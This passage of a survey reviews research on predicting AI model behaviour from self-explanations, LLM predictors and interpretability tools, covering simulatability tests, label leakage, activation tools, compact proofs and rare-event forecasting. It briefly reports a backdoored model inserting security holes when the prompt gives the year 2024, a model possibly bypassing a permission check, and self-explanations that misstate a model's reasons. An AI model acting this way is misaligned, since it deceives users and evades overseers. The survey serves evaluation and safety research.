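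| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Self-explanations improved predictions of all 18 models, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent. Larger Qwen models had higher gains, but the commercial models showed no such pattern. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, had the highest gain.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the target models' answers were partly random. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly to find out how well a predictor could do if it always predicted the most likely answer. For Qwen 3 32B, the highest possible normalised gain was 77.8 per cent, or an accuracy of about 94 per cent. The explanations achieved less than half that gain, so randomness caused only a minority of the errors.

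The averages also hide large differences between topics. The normalised gain was 42.8 per cent for diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4 per cent, so predictors did considerably worse with its explanations than without them.

### Explanations that mislead

In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would have expected it to continue again when the researchers swapped the men and the women. Instead, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. A preference for sparing women would explain both choices, though a single pair of answers is not enough to establish that preference.

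In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the target model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading". That may overstate the harm, because their definition includes cases even if all five predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation. Some cases may have been hard to predict anyway, and in others the target model may have given an unusual answer by chance.

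In the income data, these failures were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used complicated information, and there was little sign that they were hiding social bias.

### How much depends on the predictor

The gain from an explanation depends on which model is the predictor. With explanations from the same group of target models, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent, while that of Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger predictor, rose from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent. The normalised gains, which divide each increase by the room for improvement, are 34 and 23 per cent, so normalising does not remove the effect of the predictor's ability. The five predictors still largely agreed on which target models gave more helpful explanations, with a coefficient of concordance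 of 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings.

The predictors also tended to predict too many changes. When the target model gave the same answer to both questions, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8 per cent of the time without the explanation and 20.4 per cent with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 17.2 to 11.8 per cent. Part of the explanation's benefit therefore came from correcting this tendency. Many of Hong and Roth's participants tended instead to repeat the original answer, so an explanation that mainly discourages predictions of change would help them less.

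### Self-explanations and other models' explanations

An explanation might help a predictor even if it contains nothing specific to the target model, because any sensible discussion of a heart patient could make the case clearer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains, averaged over three models in each family.

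| Family of the target models | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations were better in every family, even when the other model was more capable. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short tenure, while Claude's listed several factors, including low pay and an entry-level job. GPT-5.2's answer changed for a similar employee with more education and a longer tenure. All five predictors foresaw this change after reading GPT-5.2's explanation, but none did after reading Claude's.

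Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside model cannot get from their answers. Part of this advantage could come from a model seeing its own written reasoning, but the Gemma models, which do not write out reasoning first, had a small advantage too. The result supports a modest form of the conclusion, because explanations from models in another family still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what helped the predictors was therefore not private knowledge, and a high normalised gain on its own is weak evidence that a model has described its own decision process.

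### Choosing the changed inputs

All these figures depend strongly on which changed inputs the tester chooses. Mayne and colleagues warn about three mistakes, one of which is changing too little. If every test changes only one feature, the tests can't show how the model combines features, for example whether high blood pressure affects its output more when the patient is older.

Another mistake is to change the input in irrelevant or impossible ways. Some earlier studies inserted random words or let a language model edit the input freely. When Mayne and colleagues applied one existing method to breast cancer records, it produced patient descriptions that made no medical sense. A target model's behaviour on such cases reveals little about how it treats real ones.

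The third is to move so far from the original question that the predictor needs other knowledge about the target model. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A predictor who understands the explanation knows that the model will compare weights, but also has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, so a wrong prediction would be weak evidence about the explanation.

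To avoid these problems, Mayne and colleagues took their changed inputs from the real records, using only those that differed from the original in at most two features. The normalised gain fell when they allowed up to three or five differences. Their method does not directly apply to ordinary text, which has no fixed list of features. For a set of written questions about social stereotypes, they had a language model make the changes, and the gains were only 9.4 per cent for one target model and 2.9 per cent for another. They do not know whether the subject or the method was responsible for the small gains.

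### People and language models on the same task

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth also gave their task to two LLM predictors. Explanations improved the accuracy of the 28 human participants by 2 percentage points, that of the weaker LLM predictor by about 31 points on average, and that of the stronger one by about 15.

These averages cover three target models, while people predicted only GPT-4, so the gap is approximate. The LLM predictors also had to decide whether the information allowed any inference, whereas people always had to guess. Some of the LLM predictors' gain may therefore come from answering more often once they had an explanation. Even so, a difference of 13 to 29 points is too large to ignore. Anyone who had run only the LLM predictors would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful.

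The LLM predictor's individual predictions did not match people's well either. On the questions that people answered, it made the same yes-or-no prediction as they did 60.1 per cent of the time without explanations and 59.1 per cent with them, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin flips. The LLM predictor was evidently not reasoning about GPT-4 the way people did.

The participants' notes suggest why an explanation with useful information may not help a person. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. Others relied on a convincing but irrelevant detail. One participant wrote that the explanation "already compares mail carriers to more dangerous jobs", and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how people could switch from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

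### Comparing kinds of explanation

An automatic test lets researchers compare explanations that look quite different. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave three small language models a passage from Wikipedia and a question about it. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Hong and Roth made 1,204 of these question pairs, and some of the questions had no answer in the passage.

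They tested two families of explanation. Feature attributions identify the parts of the passage that most influenced the answer, and the researchers put these into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The target model writes self-generated rationales itself, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a justification afterwards. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

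| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A whole sentence helped far more than a single word. Rewriting the attributions in more fluent language did not make them useful. DeepSeek-R1, a second LLM predictor, gave a similar ranking.

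The success of step-by-step reasoning should be interpreted with more caution. In one example, the reasoning practically contained the answer, because it noted that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine and the new question asked when that office was founded. Llama's reasoning also added 18.2 points on average when GPT-5 mini used it to predict the other two models, compared with 24.0 when GPT-5 mini used it to predict Llama itself. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the passage and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

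Other studies do not confirm that step-by-step reasoning is the better kind of explanation. Hong and Roth's earlier experiment found no clear difference between reasoning before the answer and a justification after it. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models wrote for users were more helpful than the models' reasoning, which was more than five times as long. The best format seems to depend on the task, and none of these comparisons used people as predictors.

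### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

An LLM predictor may do the target model's task itself instead of predicting what the model will do. For example, when asked how a classifier will label a film review, it can read the review and label it, as the zoologist did with the fish photographs. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, investigated how often this happens by repeating and extending the experiments in *ConSim*.

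The target models were classifiers that sorted texts by, for example, a person's occupation or the emotion expressed. The researchers balanced right and wrong outputs as Hase and Bansal had, so always giving the correct label would score 50 per cent. But LLM predictors given only a task description and the class names scored above 70 per cent on several datasets. To reach 70 per cent, a predictor that matched all the classifier's correct outputs would also have to match 40 per cent of its mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). The predictors had no examples of the classifier's outputs, so they must have tended to make the same mistakes themselves.

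Adding examples and explanations changed the predictions only slightly. For a set of biographies, one method associated the class "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another contrasted it with words such as "professor" and "faculty". Both methods scored 71.2 per cent, although the first description looks much more helpful. Explicitly telling the predictor to simulate another model generally lowered its score. Explanations made the clearest difference when the task was hard, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance.

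Poché and colleagues say that this evidence is consistent with their suspicion that the predictors ignored the explanations, but does not prove it. Some explanations may have contained little new information. The predictors were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering, so stronger predictors might behave differently.

Mayne and colleagues' test is less vulnerable to one form of this problem, because their target models were right only about 58 per cent of the time on the datasets with known answers. Knowing the correct answers would not have helped much in predicting the models' answers. But an LLM predictor can also predict well by giving its own opinions, if they resemble the target model's. When the predictors had no information about the target models' other answers, they did badly on Qwen 3 0.6B, which nearly always gave the same answer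 and behaved least like the predictors.

### Hiding the names of the classes

*ConSim* tries to prevent the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". The predictor is not given the label that means "surgeon", so it cannot answer by recognising a surgeon's biography. It has to infer which label that is from the examples and explanations.

Unfortunately, hiding the class names rewards any explanation that reveals what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately useless baseline that explains each output by naming its class, which gives no information about how the classifier decides. If the classifier outputs "surgeon", the explanation is "surgeon". This adds nothing when the names are visible, but when they are hidden it shows that Class_0 means "surgeon", and the predictor can go back to solving the task itself. The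 baseline scored higher than all the real explanation methods.

Suppose the fish model's two outputs are "A" and "B". A predictor given the explanation "A means fish" would get five of the six photographs in the first example right, and one given "the model outputs A when it detects fingers" would get all six. Both explanations are far better than guessing among unknown labels, but only the second describes the model. Removing the word "fish" from explanations would not solve the problem, because "has gills and fins" also reveals what A means.

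Poché and colleagues recommend including the baseline that names the class, so that readers can see how much of a score comes from leaked labels. They also advise testers to use more inputs that the target model gets wrong, and to choose unfamiliar or difficult tasks. A tester should use several LLM predictors, preferably capable ones, and report each predictor's results separately, with the size and statistical uncertainty of each effect.

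### When the scores apply to people

An LLM predictor can show that an explanation contains information that helps with prediction, if the tester has ruled out leaked labels, but people may not find or use that information. Explanations that don't help an LLM may still help people, as happened with GPT-4 on the hiring questions in ALMANACS.

The scores may still rank explanations in the right order. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares the results of five studies of people with the rankings produced by 14 language models that can also process images. It also works out when a ranking will stay the same if a language model replaces people, by comparing the model's error for each explanation with the gap between people's average scores. For example, suppose people score 70 per cent with explanation A and 64 per cent with B. If a language model scores 90 and 86 per cent, it is 20 points too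 high for A and 22 for B, and still puts A first. If it scores 88 and 91 per cent, it is 18 points too high for A and 27 for B. Those errors differ by 9 points, which is more than the 6-point gap between people's scores, so the ranking reverses.

Checking this condition requires some results from people. Testers who have such results for a similar task and similar explanations can rely more confidently on a large difference between LLM scores. Without them, a difference of a few points is almost no evidence of which explanation would help people more, and even a large difference is little evidence of how much people would gain.

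LLM predictors are therefore most useful for deciding what to test on people. Under the assumptions used earlier, detecting a rise from 70 to 76 per cent takes about 70 people per group. Comparing 20 explanations with a control group that sees no explanation would take 21 groups, or about 1,470 people. If an LLM predictor first narrows the 20 explanations to two, the study needs three groups, or about 210 people. The explanation that works best for people may be among the 18 discarded, so the tester could also include one or two that the LLM predictor ranked low.

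## Predicting behaviour from a model's internals

In the experiments so far, predictors worked mostly from a model's answers and explanations of those answers. Researchers can also study a network's parameters and its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing an input. Sharkey and colleagues think accurate prediction in new situations may be impossible without understanding a model's internals. To test whether information about the internals helps, researchers can compare predictors who have it with predictors who don't.

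Most research on internals uses a different test, in which researchers edit the network and check whether its output changes as expected. Geiger's swap of a stored sum is one such edit. For the invented fish model, a researcher who thinks a certain component detects fingers could switch it off and predict that the label for an angler's photograph will change to "not a fish". The researcher could instead leave the network unedited and predict its output for an input nobody has tried, such as a photograph of a hand holding a mug.

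A researcher can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose the component also responds to asparagus. Switching it off would still change the label for the photograph of the angler as predicted, but the researcher's prediction for a photograph of asparagus would be wrong.

### Which rule a network has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict models' responses to unseen inputs. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well, because each string satisfied both rules or neither. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nested rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones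 at any point.

The test strings satisfied only the equal-count rule. One such string is)(().

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening minus closing brackets so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string is true under the equal-count rule because the count ends at 0, but false under the nested rule because the count drops below 0 at the third bracket.

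All the models labelled at least 99 per cent of familiar kinds of string correctly, but they differed widely on the test strings. Sixty-six models followed the equal-count rule on every test string, and 28 followed the nested rule on at least 90 per cent of them. Another 18 used only the first bracket, although they could not have labelled the familiar strings correctly that way.

Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nested rule in the models' attention heads. An attention head is a component that determines how much each earlier part of the input contributes to a later calculation. Some heads gave all the positions where the count was negative more weight than any other position, or gave them all less. For the string above, such a head would give the third bracket the most weight or the least. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings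 that had both kinds of position. They predicted that a model with a hierarchical head would follow the nested rule on strings it had never processed.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nested rule. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head, so the method missed them.

The researchers also compared this method with predictions from the training settings alone. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen model that follows the nested rule ranks above a randomly chosen model that does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

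| Information used | Similar models seen before | New combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings were the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. For familiar combinations, the settings predicted the rule better than the internals did, partly because no one-layer model learned the nested rule, so the number of layers was enough to predict the rule in a third of the cases. For new combinations, the settings were almost useless, but the internals still helped. This result gives some support to the claim about new situations, although the researchers could score only six combinations.

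They then edited the networks by making every head attend equally to all the brackets. As expected, models with one type of hierarchical head then followed the nested rule less, but models with another type followed it more. The presence of this second type had predicted that a model would follow the nested rule, even though the heads themselves worked against it. The edits lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and their effects on those strings were only weakly correlated (0.24) with their effects on the unfamiliar test strings. Trying the edits only on familiar strings would therefore have revealed little about the unfamiliar ones.

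Edits can still help with prediction. Li and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which features that affected a model's output on familiar inputs predicted its errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features that had no such effect.

In a second task, 79 models turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb produces the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Having an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary in simpler sentences predicted the correct behaviour with a score of 0.76.

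In both tasks, the researchers knew the candidate rules in advance and had many similar models to compare. People who want to predict a commercial chatbot's behaviour usually have neither advantage.

### Whether activation tools help with language models

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviour that arose naturally in larger models. Their system, CHIVE, came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in August 2026. It runs a target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second language model reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt, reruns the target model, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A judge scores how well these experiments support the proposed explanation of the behaviour.

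In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B described a short program that picks a random number. The program multiplies a random fraction by a value called "max", rounds down and adds another called "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the results range from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. When CHIVE renamed the values "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference, so the names probably caused the mistake.

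Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They kept a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims were hard to identify because they came from edits that the investigating model had chosen to test.

The LLM predictor received the conversation, the behaviour's usual frequency and a description of the edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools up to five times to examine the target model's activations. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model that answers questions about activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, describes them in words. The third, a sparse autoencoder, breaks them down into features, each with a short description.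 The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| LLM predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The researchers also found no improvement with a second target model, with more tool calls, or after an AI agent spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

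The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see these in the conversation. Their descriptions rarely identified one as the cause of the other, and the natural-language autoencoder's did so for only 3 of 479 true claims. The autoencoder's descriptions mostly shifted Claude's answers towards predicting that an edit would have no effect, so Claude's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones.

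In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set when they stream on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter. It had leaned towards the right answer without the descriptions.

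### Training models to explain or predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to train two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour, and gave the explanations to five LLM predictors. The explanations did not help before training, but afterwards they helped the weaker predictors and made the strongest ones worse. The trained models confidently claimed that specific edits would change their behaviour, but were often wrong. A strong predictor could already judge many claims well from the conversation, so a wrong explanation could do it more harm.

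Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped across all their target models, but most of their tests used records with a fixed list of features, whereas CHIVE's cases are odd replies to long, varied prompts. The two results are compatible if models are better at explaining how a patient's age affected their answer than why they misread a program.

Training the models to answer yes or no to claims about themselves worked better, and both scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. However, a different model trained on the same data predicted the target model equally well, so there was no sign that the target was using private knowledge of itself.

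### What the CHIVE result leaves open

All three tools read activations, so the experiment did not test methods that trace how a network's components affect one another. The predictors were not allowed to edit the network, because an edit could come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The highest score they could have achieved is unknown.

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. In that setting, a tool can reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. But in most of CHIVE's cases, the cause was already in the prompt, and the difficulty was working out which part mattered.

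Anthropic uses such tools in its safety reports, for example to judge whether a model thought that bypassing a permission check was legitimate. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues say that such questions differ from the ones they studied, because the behaviour is more sophisticated and nobody can check the answers. They still advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. That seems right, since the tools failed to help where the researchers could check the answers. They also say that most case studies in Anthropic's reports do not show how much a reader could have learned from the conversation alone.

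### Turning an account of the mechanism into a guarantee

An explanation of how a network works can also support a mathematical proof about its behaviour. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer Transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average, so anyone could predict them well by naming the largest number. But the researchers wanted to prove a minimum accuracy without running all 16.8 million possible inputs.

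They first worked out the mechanism. The model's single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the model copies what the head attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 41 and the others are much smaller, 41 gets about 77 per cent of the weight and 40 gets most of the rest.

This structure reduces the number of inputs to check. For the sequence 7, 41, 12, 30, it is enough to check simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value, such as 7, 41, 7, 30 and 12, 41, 12, 30. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the model is right on all the simpler sequences, it must be right on the original. Some proofs are shorter still because they replace parts of the calculation with approximations based on the mechanism.

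| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | about 2 million | 70.2% |

A guarantee of 70.2 per cent means that the proof could not rule out errors on the rest, though the model may still be right there. The guarantee was tighter for models that matched the researchers' simplified account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any account of a mechanism, since an accurate account should give a high guarantee and a simple one should give a short proof.

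The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is that small errors build up. A proof has to assume that all the unexplained parts of a network combine in the worst possible way. Suppose a calculation multiplies ten quantities, each of which could be 10 per cent too high or too low. The result could be about 2.6 times the true value, even though in practice some errors would cancel out. When Gross and colleagues approximated three of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was so much larger than the real one that the guarantee became useless. Their models had only one layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model. They suggest that future work could estimate typical errors instead of assuming the worst.

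### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to use a model's internals to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic, even if nobody has ever seen it do so. ARC's central conjecture is that, for any type of network with random weights, some method can estimate average behaviour from the weights at least as well as running the network on a sample of inputs would, using the same amount of computation.

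In an account of this work, an ARC researcher writes that such methods should never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. He illustrates this by asking how many of the numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and 60 of them do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 60 per cent. ARC's approach starts from an argument that the share should be about half and adjusts only for the 100 numbers checked, which gives 50.0000009 per cent. If the starting argument is wrong, the estimate can be very bad, and ARC hopes that someone can then find a better argument.

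*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to simple networks with random weights, given random inputs drawn from a bell curve. Many of the networks' units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If a unit's input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The formula gives this immediately, while an average of a thousand samples could easily be off by 0.03.

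Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve exactly and the units vary together. Wu and colleagues track this with cumulants, numbers that describe the units' averages, their spread, how they vary together, and how they depart from a bell curve. They calculate each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. Tracking more cumulants usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

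For networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was about 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events, such as an output above a high threshold. In one test, it used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. If an event has a probability of one in 570,000, a sample of that size would miss it 99 times in 100 and give an estimate of zero. The method's typical error for such events was less than 30 per cent. OpenAI forecast misbehaviour by counting cases in a model's replies, so it would have needed far more replies to cover events this rare.

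These results are still far from ARC's aim. The accuracy guarantees apply only to random networks, and training gives a network structure that a method built for random weights will miss. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC plans to record a network's structure as it forms during training, but the researcher says ARC does not yet fully understand even one substantial example. Real prompts are another problem because they don't follow a known formula.

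### Making claims about internals testable

Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim is one that some result could prove wrong. A reproducible one holds up when researchers repeat the analysis or change the data, and a predictive one lets them anticipate failures no one has seen yet.

Lee and colleagues give the example of a program that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as masculine. Suppose researchers find a unit in the network that is active whenever this happens, but in their data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The unit could be detecting doctors, which would suggest bias, or men. To find out which, the researchers need to test sentences such as ones about a male teacher, where only a unit that detects men would be active. Lee and colleagues also cite a feature that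 seemed to represent refusal in chat conversations but did not work the same way on ordinary web text.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that heat maps and studies of single neurons encourage intuitions that nobody tests. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) adds that different claims need different tests. Researchers can check whether a model satisfies a formal constraint by mathematics alone, but they need a study with people to test whether people can predict the model's behaviour on unseen inputs.

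Lee and colleagues want claims to identify stable causes, so that developers can fix faults. The attention heads that Li and colleagues studied would not always meet that standard, but they still predicted which rule a model would follow. This is enough for a prediction test as long as the new models resemble those in which researchers found the pattern. If developers train a model very differently, the pattern may no longer predict the rule, and nobody could tell in advance without knowing the cause.

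In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object to looking for beliefs, desires and intentions in a language model by studying only its internals. Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a small classifier trained to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. One such probe worked on positive statements but failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth.

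Even a reliable probe might not show that the model believes a statement. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. Acceptance and belief can both guide action and fit with a person's other commitments. According to Friedman and Duede, acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence. To tell them apart in a language model, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence and observe what the model does. Friedman and Duede therefore want to combine tools that examine internals with demanding tests of behaviour in many contexts.

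Their argument applies most strongly to claims about mental states. Compact proofs and ARC's estimates make no such claims, so it mostly does not apply to them. Tests of behaviour also show only what a model does in the contexts someone thinks to try. Studying a model's internals could suggest other contexts to test. For example, one model inserted security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and studying its internals could suggest changing the year.

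## Judging what a successful test shows

Suppose a predictor studies a chatbot's outputs or internals, then correctly predicts what it will do in 300 conversations that a tester picked at random from normal use. If the predictions were wrong for 1 per cent of all such conversations, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only 4.9 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup>). The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate in normal use is below about 1 per cent.

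A rate of 1 per cent would still mean 100,000 surprises in ten million conversations. If *n* random inputs produce no surprise, the rate is probably below about 3/*n*.

| Random inputs without a surprise | Upper limit on the surprise rate | Surprises this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

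These limits assume a single attempt. If 20 predictors each have a surprise rate of 1 per cent and make their mistakes independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them gets all 300 conversations right. If a developer reports only that successful attempt, the perfect score is much weaker evidence than it would be from a single attempt.

The limits also apply only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample. Someone who wrongly believes that the invented fish model detects fish could predict it perfectly on 300 random photographs from an angling club, because nearly all of them show people holding their catch. That result would give no limit on the surprise rate for a shop's photographs of people holding mugs.

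### Average and worst-case claims

A surprise rate is an average, so it does not show how serious the surprises are or who will encounter them. If one prompt in a million gets a chatbot to reveal an address, an ordinary user will probably never type it, but an attacker can search for that prompt and post it online for others to use.

The claim that a chatbot never gives away an address is a worst-case claim, so no random sample could establish it without covering every possible conversation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A random sample of a million would miss it about nine times in ten. The compact proofs described earlier need no sample, but they give a limit on the average error rate and cannot rule out a particular error.

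### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that people use language models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such events from small samples. Their method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour. Prompts can differ in this probability even when none has yet produced the behaviour. For example, a prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 is riskier than one that it refuses every time.

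The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier prompts. The researchers plot each of the ten highest scores in the sample against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, these points should often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of prompts.

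In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts typically has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The size of the chance's base-10 logarithm falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The straight line implies that it will fall by a quarter of its current size each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | Size of the logarithm (base 10) | Chance for the riskiest prompt |
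|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | about 1 in 50 |

The total risk can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is 86 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast results for much larger sets. In most of these tests, they calculated the model's probability of giving one particular sentence of instructions, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of replies. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was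 off by a factor of ten. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen risk | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, it came within a factor of ten in 86 per cent of cases. It underestimated the risk of the riskiest prompt 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for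 the bell curve. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

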